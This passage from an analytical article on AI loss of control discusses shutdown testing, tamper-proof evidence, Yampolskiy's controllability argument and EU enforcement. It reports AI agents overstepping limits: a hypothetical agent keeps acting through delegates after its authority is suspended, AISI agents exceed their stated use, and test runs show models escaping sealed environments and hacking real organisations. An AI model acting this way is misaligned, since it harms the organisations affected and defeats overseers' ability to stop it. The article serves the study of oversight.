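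In the article's hypothetical example, an operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The screen shows that the suspension went through, but the system had delegated part of the work to another agent, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

An assessor can test a shutdown by withdrawing the system's authority halfway through a task and checking whether every process stops. Delegation makes a complete stop much harder. If an agent has passed work to 20 others, and a stop order has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, all 20 will stop only about 82% of the time.

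The assessor should also time the whole response, from the unauthorised action to confirmation that it has ended. Averages can be misleading. If 99 stops take one second each and one takes ten minutes, the average is seven seconds, but one stop in 100 has still missed a 30-second deadline. At AISI, stopping the runs took less than an hour, but the behaviour had begun about three days before the alert, so a faster stop button would have made little difference. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

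Operators need evidence from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, not from the AI itself, and the AI must be unable to alter these records. If the records show that the AI exceeded its authority, the article calls this a boundary violation. If they show that people could not contain the AI in time, operational control has failed. If the records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the operator should reduce the AI's permissions until evidence justifies restoring them. Withdrawing an AI system can also be dangerous, so the article recommends that operators test a safer mode beforehand and practise working without the AI.

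The article classifies the AISI incident as unauthorised activity followed by containment. This is generous, because the article's own standard requires accountable people to contain the activity. The reviewer who blocked the malicious code had no responsibility for AISI's agents. If a less careful reviewer had accepted the code before July 28, AISI might have intervened too late.

### Yampolskiy's argument and sufficient control

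The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that no amount of testing can make advanced AI fully controllable. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he places the burden of proof on those who claim that control is possible. He argues that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but nobody has shown that people can control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks technology will eventually produce one and humanity may get only one chance to control it.

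Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest area. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. The car's judgement may make the trip safer, but the more the car relies on it, the less the passenger decides. Explicit control also leads to a paradox, because an AI ordered to disobey violates the order whether it obeys or not. Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when human survival is at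 stake.

Risk analysts can reply that they have never needed complete control, only enough for a stated use. The mildest rated class for a steering fault, C1, still allows up to 1% of drivers to fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this reply. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control depends on who holds it and at what level. People could lose control of one AI system and still control what they care about, such as their food supply. The paper also cites the philosopher Vacek, who considers limited yet considerable control over AI desirable.

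This reply works well against the paradox. A company that needs its coding agent to stop within a minute is unaffected if the agent cannot follow an order to disobey, and TS 8200 counts only feasible instructions. The worst-case argument also does not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable. A method that controlled a superintelligence would probably work on them, but they may be controllable without such a method. Yampolskiy agrees that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and leaves systems between that and superintelligence to future work.

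Sufficient control is a defensible standard only if the system stays within its stated use and a failure is survivable. In AISI's test, the agents went beyond their stated use. A 1 in 1,000 annual risk of human extinction would add up to almost 10% over a century, and nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, because the first failure would end the test. Yampolskiy's objection therefore holds for any system that could cause extinction, but a measured failure rate is enough for an agent with narrow permissions whose worst failure is a lost day's work.

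### EU enforcement in December 2026

The EU code largely lets developers decide how much control is sufficient. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, justifies which risks it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. Developers can also comply with the AI Act by means other than the code.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and recall them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

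The Commission's first inquiries about loss of control concern other incidents from the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

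Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The code's wording is less favourable to the companies, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the Commission may have to establish that the Act applies to these tests before it can penalise anyone for losing control of a model during one.
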